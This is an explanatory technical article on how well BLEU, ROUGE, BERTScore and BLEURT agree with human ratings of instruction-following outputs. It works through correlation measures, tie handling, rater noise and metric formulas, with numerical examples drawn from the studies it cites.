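# How well BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT agree with human judgements of instruction-following outputs

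## How a metric is checked against human ratings

BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT are automatic metrics that score a machine-written text by comparing it with a reference (an answer to the same task by a person or another model). BLEU appeared in 2002 for machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 for summaries. BERTScore and BLEURT, both from 2020, compare the texts using neural networks. All four take little compute, and researchers now also use them to evaluate language models that follow open-ended instructions.

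A metric's score is useful only if it rises and falls with the quality readers find in the text. Researchers test this by comparing metric scores with human judgements of the same texts, a process they call meta-evaluation.

### One instruction, many good answers

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022), an early paper on training models to follow instructions, gives a simple formal description of the task. An instruction I describes in ordinary language what to do, an input X supplies any material, and the model M must produce an output Y, so that M(I, X) = Y. The input can be empty. "Write an essay about school safety" is a complete instruction, but a dataset could also store it as a general request for an essay with "school safety" as the input. The text the model returns is the response.

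Most instructions have no single right answer, unlike a question about the tallest mountain in the world. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the model GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to an earlier model, GPT-4. They ended with 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones, so about three quarters of these were open-ended (calculated from the two counts). The proportion is only a rough guide to what people ask, because a model did the sorting and no query was longer than 200 characters.

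Open-ended instructions are a problem for any metric that depends on a reference. *HELM Instruct*, an evaluation framework from Stanford (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a request for a weekend activity. If the reference suggests sports, a response that suggests dinner with friends may be just as good, but it will get a very low ROUGE or BERTScore because it has so little in common with the reference.

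A metric can give a low score to an output that expresses the reference's meaning in different words. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a translation that calls the apple "my favorite fruit" where the reference has "my most loved fruit", and rewords the rest of the sentence similarly. Its BLEU score is 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding three references that word the same meaning differently raises the score to 0.251. The paper also found that most new text-generation benchmarks in 2023 had a single reference, and that the others typically had two or three. Paraphrased references help less with open-ended instructions than with translation, because paraphrases of one answer, such as advice to play sports, don't cover valid answers with different content, such as a suggestion to have dinner.

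Some researchers therefore don't use automatic metrics for this kind of task. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a study of instruction training, used the 252 user-oriented instructions from *Self-Instruct*, each with one worked instance. The researchers considered the tasks too diverse for automatic metrics or ordinary crowd workers, so they rated the responses themselves.

### The procedure

The standard way to validate a metric is to collect human judgements of system outputs and correlate them with the metric's scores (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026, *LLM as a Meta-Judge*). This takes four steps.

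1. Several systems respond to the same instructions. A system is one language model, or one version of it, and an item is one instruction together with the responses to it.
2. People rate the responses, rank them, or choose the better of two.
3. The researchers run the metric on the same responses, comparing each with the reference for its instruction.
4. They compute how far the two sets of scores agree.

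Studies differ most in how they collect human ratings. *REFINE-AF* used *Self-Instruct*'s four-level scale, from A (valid and satisfactory) to D (irrelevant or completely invalid). In *HELM Instruct*, workers answered five multiple-choice questions about each response, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, and each answer corresponded to a score from 1 to 5. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw two conversations side by side and rated their preference from 1 to 7. At least three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers.

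Scores are harder to average when some raters are strict and others generous. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that has shaped most of these methods. In 2019, its raters scored translations on a slider from 0 to 100. The organisers then used control items to help remove poor-quality annotations, put each rater's scores on a common scale, and took the mean for each system (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020, *Tangled up in BLEU*).

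Zhang and colleagues paid $0.76, before platform charges, for two human annotations of one response. Eigler and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute for human ratings, in which a language model damages reference texts to a known degree. A good metric should give lower scores to the texts with more damage. The resulting ranking of metrics closely matched the ranking from human judgements in some question-answering tests, but did so much less reliably in summarisation and translation.

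### Kendall tau and Pearson r

Suppose that four systems have answered the same instructions and that the researchers have averaged each system's scores. The numbers are invented.

| System | Mean human rating (1–5) | Mean metric score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 20 |
| B | 3.0 | 30 |
| C | 3.5 | 26 |
| D | 4.5 | 36 |

Kendall tau uses only the order. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether metric and raters put the two in the same order. If they do, the pair is concordant. If they put them in opposite order, it is discordant. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n systems:

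τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four systems make six pairs. Five are concordant, meaning the metric and the human ratings put the two systems in the same order. The pair B and C is discordant, because people preferred C and the metric scored B higher. Kendall's τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total, so here τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and a metric unrelated to the ratings would average 0.

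Pearson r uses the sizes of the scores and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x for metric scores, z for human ratings and a bar for the mean:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

The mean rating is 3.25, so the four systems deviate from it by −1.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 1.25. The mean metric score is 28, with deviations of −8, 2, −2 and 8. Multiplying the deviations system by system gives 10, −0.5, −0.5 and 10, which add up to 19. The squared deviations add up to 3.25 for the ratings and 136 for the metric. So r = 19/√(3.25 × 136) = 0.90. The swap of B and C costs little here because the two systems lie close together on both scales. (A third coefficient, Spearman's rho, is Pearson r computed on ranks.)

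With only four systems, tau can take just seven values, and 4 of the 24 possible orderings give 0.67 or more. A metric that ranked the systems at random would therefore do at least as well as this one a sixth of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues also used only four systems, all of them sizes of Llama 2. They correlated 160 benchmarks with human preferences over these models and found mostly strong correlations. With so few models from one family, any benchmark that improves steadily with size will correlate with any human rating that does the same.

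### Ties

The formula above, also known as tau-a, assumes that no two scores are equal. Human ratings of single responses often are. For example, if five responses to one instruction are rated on a four-level scale, at least two must get the same rating. Metrics can produce ties too. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a tie ratio of 0.53 for BLEU across the datasets it collected, compared with 0.02 for ROUGE-L (a common form of ROUGE) and 0.01 for BERTScore.

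Tau-b adjusts for this. In the notation of Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, T_h is the number of pairs that tie only in the human ratings and T_m the number that tie only in the metric scores:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)]

Suppose four responses to one instruction have human ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 2 and metric scores of 31, 28, 30 and 12. The first two have equal human ratings, so T_h = 1. Of the other five pairs, four are concordant and one is discordant. Tau-a is 3/6 = 0.50, and tau-b is 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. The adjustment matters more for a metric that reproduces the human ratings exactly, including the tie, because its tau-a would be only 5/6 = 0.83 but its tau-b would be 1.

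Tau-b also has weaknesses. It ignores pairs that tie on both sides, so a metric gets no credit for correctly predicting that two responses are equally good. Pairwise accuracy, the alternative that Deutsch and colleagues propose, counts such pairs as agreement. If every response to an instruction has the same human rating, or the same metric score, calculating tau-b requires dividing by zero, and researchers usually leave the item out. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can be exploited by rounding a translation metric's scores into a few coarse steps. More items dropped out, and the average correlation over the remaining items rose by a large margin.

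### When the two coefficients disagree

Here are four more invented systems and two invented metrics, P and Q.

| System | Human rating | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 4.0 | 42 | 11 |
| G | 4.1 | 41 | 12 |
| H | 4.2 | 40 | 90 |
| Pearson r | | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Kendall tau | | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Metric P separates one very bad system, E, from three good ones but ranks the good ones in reverse order. Its Pearson r is still almost perfect because E lies so far from the others that it alone determines the fitted line. Without E, r falls to −1. Metric Q ranks all four systems correctly, but its scores cluster at the low end and then jump, so the points are far from a straight line.

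The pattern of metric P is common in real data. Mathur and colleagues re-examined the 2019 WMT results for 22 systems translating from English to German. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text, had an r of 0.92 with human scores. Removing two outlying systems lowered this to −0.01 and lowered BLEU's r from 0.97 to 0.81. Removing outliers can also raise r. For Gujarati to English, where most metrics had scored the outlier too high, BLEU's r rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Small samples are just as unreliable. For German to English, BLEU's r was 1 over the systems that people had ranked second to fifth, and −1 over the top four.

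Anyone choosing between systems needs them ranked in the right order, which favours Kendall's tau. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of human evaluation in translation, used tau instead of the customary Pearson correlation for this reason, and because one of its two language pairs had only seven systems. Where the size of a difference also matters, Deutsch and colleagues advise reporting both.

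### Three levels of agreement

Either coefficient can go with several ways of grouping the scores. Take four systems and 252 instructions, which makes 1,008 responses.

The system-level correlation compares the four systems' average metric scores with their average human ratings, with both averages taken over all instructions. This is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know which model is better.

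**Item-level correlation** is the average of 252 coefficients, one for each instruction. Each coefficient measures the correlation between the metric scores of the instruction's four responses and their human ratings. The average shows whether the metric tends to give better responses to the same instruction higher scores, which a program needs when it generates several answers and keeps one.

A **pooled** correlation compares all 1,008 metric scores with all 1,008 human ratings at once, regardless of instruction or system. It helps show whether a score means the same thing across instructions and systems, which matters to anyone applying a single threshold, such as discarding every response that scores below 50.

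The correlation can differ widely between levels, as in an example where three systems respond to two instructions. On a translation request, the metric gives them 60, 70 and 80 and people give them 2, 3 and 4. On the weekend question, the metric gives 10, 15 and 20 and people give 3, 4 and 5. Within each instruction r is 1, so the item-level correlation is 1, but the pooled correlation is −0.32. This happens because translations stay closer to the reference than weekend plans do, so a poor translation scores 60 and an excellent plan scores only 20. The metric correctly ranks responses to the same instruction, but a threshold of 50 would discard every weekend plan.

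Papers use different names for these levels. Gao and colleagues call the pooled correlation "global" and the item-level one "input level", and they use "item level" for the correlation across instructions within one system. Deutsch and colleagues call the pooled correlation "no-grouping" and the item-level one "group-by-item". A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing its level, partly because averaging can raise it.

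Gao and colleagues also tested how consistently each level of correlation ranks metrics, using 32 metrics and six datasets. They split each dataset in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half, and computed the tau between the two rankings. Pooled Pearson gave the most stable rankings, with an average tau of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for system-level Kendall. A ranking of metrics by system-level tau can therefore easily change with another sample of instructions. Stability alone is not a reason to use pooled Pearson, though, because a developer choosing a model also needs a correlation that fits their question. None of the six datasets tested general instruction following.

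### The ratings are noisy too

Human ratings, treated as the truth so far, are themselves measurements. Raters make mistakes, interpret unclear tasks differently and have different tastes. Zhang and colleagues give two responses to a question about smelly gym shoes, one two sentences long and the other with a long list of steps. A reader who values detail will prefer the list, while one in a hurry will prefer the shorter response. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements for each example and found that people often disagreed when choosing between two responses to an open-ended query.

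Annotator agreement varies with the task and how agreement is measured. In *TaP* (2025), which uses language models to generate preference data, agreement between human annotators was nearly 80% on a sample of 300 prompts with two responses each. In *HELM Instruct*, ratings of individual responses by four evaluators (two pools of paid workers and two language models) had pairwise correlations of 0.48 to 0.72, even though the workers had passed a screening test. The evaluators disagreed most on conciseness and understandability.

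Percentage agreement overstates how well raters agree, because people who guess also agree some of the time. The kappa family of measures corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). If two raters agree on 80% of choices between two responses, and guessing would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, estimating chance agreement from the labels people gave, and it can treat a 4 as closer to a 5 than to a 1.

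Noise in the ratings limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Suppose a second panel of equally good raters would produce average ratings that correlate at 0.64 with those of the first. Even a metric that measured quality perfectly would then be expected to reach only √0.64 = 0.8, assuming the raters' errors are random. A correlation of 0.5, which would be weak if the raters nearly always agreed, is therefore respectable if they seldom do.

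A metric that agrees with people as well as people agree with each other is not necessarily good enough to replace them, as Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond correlation*. They used a dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet judge the same examples, then split the results by how far the people agreed. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

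| Examples | Share of data | Between humans | Human majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All annotators agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At least 80% agree, but not all | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than 80% agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Where the people were unanimous, and the answer was presumably clear, the model fell well short of them, with agreement of 0.83 against their 1.00. The 1.00 is true by construction, so the 0.83 is the informative figure. The model seems to match the people overall only because it catches up on the examples where they disagreed. Catching up there is easy, because when two people have given different labels, even a random third label cannot agree less than they do.

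The same split has a different effect on ROUGE. On a set of summaries that three experts had rated, Elangovan and colleagues report a tau of 0.14 between the coherence ratings and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. Tau was 0.28 on the 12% of summaries where the experts were unanimous. For relevance, it rose from 0.26 to 0.30. Noisy ratings had lowered the measured agreement between the metric and people, but the agreement was still weak when the experts were unanimous.

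Adding more raters does not remove an error that they all share. The *REFINE-AF* raters could see the reference answers, which may have led them to score responses that resembled the reference slightly higher. This would make a metric that rewards the same resemblance appear to agree better with human judgement. The choice of raters also matters. When *Experts, Errors, and Context* replaced the original WMT 2020 ratings with ratings based on a detailed classification of errors, the ranking of the metrics changed completely.

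## How BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT compute a score

BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a response shares with its reference. BERTScore compares the words in the two texts using a neural network's representation of their meaning. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict the rating a person would give.

In an example from *SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), the instruction was to give examples of what people usually say when someone arrives safely. The reference was "Glad you made it safe and sound," and one model responded "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues." A human annotator gave this response an A, the best rating, but it scored 6.57 out of 100 on BLEU and 0.143 out of 1 on ROUGE-L.

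### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) because human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive, according to *TensorBLEU* (2025), a paper on a faster implementation of the metric.

BLEU splits both texts into tokens (words and punctuation marks) and then looks at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates a precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

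pₙ = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the response

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. In the example above, the response "you you you you" has a single-word precision of 1/4 with clipping and 1 without it.

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

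BLEU needs a brevity penalty (BP) because a very short response can get high precision by including only a few safe words. For a response of c tokens and a reference of r tokens, BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Most software multiplies the final score by 100.

The reference and the response in the example both have eight tokens, counting the full stop, so BP is 1. These are the counts:

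| n | N-grams in the response | Matches | Precision used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 ("you" and the full stop) | 2/8 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1/40 |

A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so without an adjustment this response would score 0. Smoothing avoids this by replacing the zeros with small positive values. The figures here come from exponential smoothing, the default in SacreBLEU, a standard implementation that Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, introduced. It replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4 and the next with 1/8. The two-token precision is therefore (1/2)/7 = 1/14, and the others follow in the same way. The result is:

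BLEU = 100 × (2/8 × 1/14 × 1/24 × 1/40)^(1/4) = 6.57

The only matching tokens are "you" and the full stop, and the rest of the score comes from smoothing. "Please wash the dishes before you leave." would be a useless answer to the instruction, but it also scores 6.57 because it has the same number of tokens and the same two matches.

The score for the same pair depends on the smoothing method. Hugging Face's documentation for SacreBLEU lists four smoothing options. Recalculating the example with their default values gives 0 with no smoothing, 3.3 with "floor", 6.57 with exponential smoothing and 16.5 with "add-k". Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score* function follows SacreBLEU but leaves smoothing off by default, so the pair would score 0 there.

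Smoothing rarely matters in translation research, because BLEU was designed to score a whole test set at once. It adds up the matches and the n-grams over all responses before dividing, and a whole test set almost always contains some four-token matches. Researchers who score each response separately must apply the formula to very small counts.

Adding up the counts across responses also gives long responses more weight. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, of which 8 match, and another has 90 tokens, of which 18 match. The combined precision is 26/100 = 0.26, but the average of the two precisions is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. A dataset's BLEU score can therefore differ a lot from the average of its responses' BLEU scores.

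BLEU can use several references. An n-gram then counts as a match if it occurs in any of them, so a response can collect matches from different references, which usually raises the score. Post scored the same translations from one English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, so scores that use different numbers of references aren't comparable. The BLEUBERI study has also tested BLEU with references written by models instead of people.

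### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin developed ROUGE, which stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Recall is the share of the reference that the response covers. It suits summarisation because the main worry there is that a summary omits something important.

ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams, as BLEU does, but ROUGE-1 uses only single words and ROUGE-2 only pairs:

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

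Current software usually also reports precision, the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the response, and combines precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the response to the example were "You made it home safe", the longest common subsequence would be "you made it safe", which is four words long. The response has five words and the reference has seven, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/7 and F1 is 0.67. ROUGE-2 gives the same response an F1 of only 0.40, because "home" separates "it" from "safe".

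For the model's actual response, the longest common subsequence is the single word "you". Aynetdinov and Akbik used Google Research's implementation, which ignores punctuation, so both texts have seven words, and precision, recall and F1 are all 1/7 = 0.143. The sentence about washing the dishes also has seven words, including "you", so it gets the same score.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. They point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". The sentence about imported cars has the right meaning, but it shares only one word with the reference, while the other shares two.

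BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. "Bank" therefore gets a different embedding in a sentence about rivers than in one about money. BERTScore then compares every token in the response with every token in the reference using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two embeddings point in similar directions.

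Each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text. Recall is the average of these best similarities over the reference tokens, and precision is the average over the response tokens:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x stands for the reference tokens, y for the response tokens, and |x| and |y| for their numbers. F1 combines P and R as in ROUGE.

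Suppose the reference is "safe and sound", the response is "without issues", and the similarities are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Reference token | "without" | "issues" |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "and" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "sound" | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Recall is the mean of the highest values in each row (0.7, 0.5 and 0.8), which is 0.67. Precision is the mean of the highest values in each column (0.6 and 0.8), which is 0.70, so F1 is 0.68. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues call this use of the highest values greedy matching. It lets "safe" and "sound" both match "issues", which BLEU's clipping would not allow.

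BERTScore has two optional steps that change its scores. Inverse document frequency weighting gives more weight to tokens that occur in few of the test set's references, so "cars" counts for more than "the". Rescaling spreads out the raw scores, which fall in a narrow range. It converts each score s to (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences for the same language and model. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25. Rescaling doesn't affect how BERTScore ranks responses or how well it correlates with human judgements, but it makes a fixed threshold meaningless unless one knows whether the scores were rescaled.

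The main test of BERTScore used translations from the 2018 WMT contest, produced by 149 systems in 14 language directions. BLEU left little room for improvement at system level. Excluding the two directions that involve Turkish, its Pearson correlation with human scores ranged from 0.947 to 0.995, and that of BERTScore's F1 ranged from 0.967 to 0.999.

Turkish to English was the exception. BERTScore's correlation (r) was 0.499 and BLEU's was 0.657, but only five systems took part. The researchers also created 10,000 artificial systems by mixing the real systems' translations, and on these BERTScore had the higher correlation, 0.760 against 0.586. The original Turkish result is therefore weak evidence against BERTScore.

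BERTScore's advantage was much clearer for individual sentences, where its Kendall tau was higher than BLEU's in all 14 translation directions. For the seven directions into English, the average was 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.23 for BLEU (recalculated from the published table). The advantage was less clear for identifying the best system. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of the artificial systems and checked whether the system the metric scored highest was also the one people had rated highest. For German to English, the two matched 82.4% of the time with BERTScore and 80.3% with BLEU. For English to Finnish, they matched less than 9% of the time with either metric.

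"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also tests the metrics on image captions, which leave more freedom than translations do. The test covered 12 systems, with about five reference captions for each image. One of the two human measures was the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. BLEU's Pearson r with this share was −0.02 and ROUGE-L's was 0.09. For BERTScore, r was 0.89 for recall, −0.11 for precision and 0.32 for F1. The paper recommends F1 based on the translation results, but F1 would have been a poor choice for captions.

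### BLEURT

BERTScore uses a language model as it is, with a fixed rule for matching tokens. BLEURT has no such rule. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, put the reference and the response into BERT together, and trained the model to output a rating. BERT summarises the pair in a single vector v, and the score is a weighted sum of that vector's entries:

ŷ = Wv + b

Training adjusts W, b and BERT's parameters to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and the human rating. BLEURT needs a reference as one of its two inputs, although Aynetdinov and Akbik describe it as reference-free.

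Because human ratings are scarce, BLEURT was first trained on artificial examples. These paired 1.8 million Wikipedia passages with about 6.5 million altered versions, made by having BERT fill in masked words, by translating passages into another language and back, and by deleting words. BLEURT learned to predict several properties of each pair, including its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one text implied or contradicted the other. It was then trained on human ratings, mainly of news translations from the WMT contests.

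Sellam and colleagues compared the metrics on three years of translations into English. The figures are average Kendall taus for individual sentences.

| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, by sentence | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore with BERT | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

BLEURT came first each year, although by the contest's own measure for 2019 it tied on average with BERTScore using RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The fall after 2017 is partly due to noisier ratings in the later test sets. The 2017 organisers had collected 15 ratings for each translation.

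A metric that learns from ratings can fail on texts unlike those in its training data. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training BLEURT mostly on badly rated translations and testing it mostly on good ones. As the test translations got better, every metric agreed less with people. As the training data was skewed further towards bad translations, BLEURT trained without the artificial examples soon did worse than BLEU, while BLEURT trained with them did worse only in the most extreme case. BLEURT's scores for responses from current language models should therefore be treated with caution, because these responses differ in both quality and kind from the translations it was trained on.

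### The effect of length

Most BLEURT training pairs consist of sentences or short passages, but a response to an instruction can run to several paragraphs. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and BLEURT has to fit both the response and the reference within that limit, so its score for a long response may depend only on the beginning. BERTScore processes the two texts separately, so with BERT or RoBERTa each text can use up to 512 tokens.

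BLEU and ROUGE have no such limit. Length affects them through the arithmetic, as two more responses to the "safe and sound" example show:

| Response | BLEU | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Glad you made it" | 36.8 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| "Glad you made it safe and sound. Dinner will be ready in an hour." | 44.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Every n-gram in the short response matches, but the brevity penalty reduces its BLEU score to 36.8. The long response contains the entire reference and incurs no brevity penalty, but it scores below 50 out of 100 because the extra sentence lowers all four precisions.

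ROUGE recall has the opposite bias, since extra words can never reduce it. This did little harm in summarisation contests that set a length limit, such as the 100 words allowed in one 2004 task. Without a limit, a model could raise its recall by writing more. F1 balances the two biases, but it still favours responses about as long as the reference.

Response length affects BERTScore similarly. A longer response gives each reference token more possible matches, which tends to raise recall, but extra tokens without a close match lower precision.

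This matters when the reference is shorter than a good answer. The instruction in the example asked for more than one phrase, but the reference contains only one. A response that listed five suitable phrases would follow the instruction better but would probably score lower on BLEU.

### Wrong answers with the right words

None of the four metrics takes the instruction as input. If a user asks for a reply in French or in fewer than 20 words, the requirement affects the score only as far as the reference reflects it. A response that ignores the requirement but resembles the reference is penalised only slightly.

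Small changes in wording can also reverse the meaning of a response. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is suitable for children, and the reference is "The medicine is safe for children." The scores below use the same settings as before.

| Response | BLEU | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "The medicine is not safe for children." | 50.0 | 0.92 |
| "Children can take this medicine safely." | 7.8 | 0.17 |

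The response that contradicts the reference scores far higher than the one that agrees with it. A response with a wrong number can also score high. If the reference is "Take 5 mg twice a day with food." and the response changes 5 to 50, BLEU is 75.1 and ROUGE-L is 0.88, because both metrics count the wrong dose as one mismatched word.

BERTScore should do better, because changing a word also changes the embeddings of the words around it. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested a related problem using pairs of sentences that contain nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning above a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. Guessing would give 0.5.

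| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | Pairs with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L were little more accurate than guessing on the swapped pairs. BERTScore kept most of its accuracy but ranked nearly a third of the comparisons incorrectly. The test didn't isolate negations or numbers, so it gives only a rough idea of how BERTScore would score the medicine examples. Some of BLEURT's training is relevant to those examples, because its synthetic training data included judgements of whether one text contradicts another. Sellam and colleagues found that this part of the training improved BLEURT's agreement with human ratings of translations.

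The opposite problem, a good answer that has little in common with the reference, is harder to solve with a better measure of similarity. "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues" means roughly the same as its reference, and BERTScore or BLEURT can in principle give it a high score. Aynetdinov and Akbik's SemScore, which compares one embedding of each whole text, can too. But even a perfect measure of similarity would give a low score to a good weekend suggestion that differs from the one in the reference.

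Extra references with different answers can help because BERTScore and BLEURT compare the response with each one and keep the highest score, so the response needs to resemble only one of them.

### Settings that change the score

Published scores for the same metric often aren't comparable. Post calculated BLEU for one system's German–English translations using several common ways of splitting text into tokens, and got scores from 31.2 to 33.0. Ignoring capitalization raised the highest score to 34.2. Post notes that differences of this size are often larger than the improvements papers report for new methods.

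The size of the effect depends on the text. In the "safe and sound" example, a tokeniser that left the full stop attached to the last word would remove one of the two matches but also reduce the number of n-grams. These changes happen to cancel out, so BLEU stays at 6.57.

SacreBLEU deals with this problem by doing the tokenisation itself and printing a signature, a short record of the settings. Two SacreBLEU scores are comparable if their signatures are the same. According to *TensorBLEU*, SacreBLEU has become the standard for published results. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often left out the signature and that some compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools. In the review's test, one common combination of punctuation clean-up and tokenisation raised BLEU by several points.

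ROUGE has its own settings, including the variant (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L) and whether the score is recall, precision or F1. Readers can't reproduce a score if a paper labels it only "ROUGE".

BERTScore's most important setting is the language model that supplies the embeddings, or backbone. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised its average tau on the 2017 translations from 0.533 to 0.580, which closed about half of its gap with BLEURT. The layer that the embeddings come from also matters, and Zhang, Kishore and colleagues used older translation data to choose the best one for each model. Aynetdinov and Akbik used a newer backbone, a version of DeBERTa, because it had the highest reported correlation with human judgement at the time. Their BERTScore results may therefore not apply to a study that uses the original BERT.

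BLEURT comes in several trained versions, called checkpoints. In the 2020 paper, the larger of two versions had an average tau of 0.625 on the 2017 translations, and the smaller had 0.610. When trained without the artificial examples, they had 0.598 and 0.568. A study should name the checkpoint it used, since the score depends on what that version learned.

### How the four compared on older tasks

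By 2021, researchers were using BLEU and BERTScore for tasks other than translation, but few had tried BLEURT on them. In *BEAMetrics*, Scialom and Hill (2021) collected 11 datasets of human judgements to see how well the metrics worked across tasks. They cover translation, summarisation, simplification, image captions, descriptions of structured data and question answering. The systems evaluated are now old and none of the datasets tests general instruction following, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

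The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of correctness. Every row except the last uses one reference per output, as is usual in instruction datasets.

| Task | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing structured data (WebNLG) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Simplifying text (Asset) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Translation (WMT 2019) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
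| Summarisation (SummEval) | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Answering questions (Efficient QA) | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Answering questions about images (OkVQA) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 11 datasets, one reference (recalculated) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 11 datasets, all references (recalculated) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The paper's own averages are much lower, at 0.12 to 0.14 with all references. They equal the sum of each metric's correlations divided by 32, although there are only 11 datasets. The mistake doesn't change the order of the metrics.

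BLEURT had the highest average of the four metrics, which surprised Scialom and Hill because it was trained on ratings of translations. But its lead over ROUGE-L was small and disappeared on the summaries and both sets of questions in the table. ROUGE-L did best on question answering, probably because many of the answers were short facts that either contained the expected words or didn't.

Scialom and Hill argue that metrics do worse when a task allows many different correct answers or requires general knowledge. The questions about images have both features, and all four correlations there were 0.20 or lower. Disagreement between raters can't fully explain this, since Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was 0.67. Open-ended instructions often have both features too. But the image dataset has only 300 examples, and its answers came from one system built on GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

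Scialom and Hill also checked how well length alone predicted the ratings. On RealSumm, another set of summaries, length had a correlation of 0.29 with correctness. BERTScore's precision had the same correlation, while its F1 reached 0.39 and ROUGE-L reached 0.43.

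## Twelve models ranked on 252 instructions: the SemScore study

Aynetdinov and Akbik tested all four metrics on responses to open-ended instructions. They ranked 12 language models by human ratings and by each metric's scores, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. Their own metric, SemScore, agreed best with the human ratings. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the published tables are detailed enough to recalculate many results, and they show how much a system-level correlation can depend on one or two systems.

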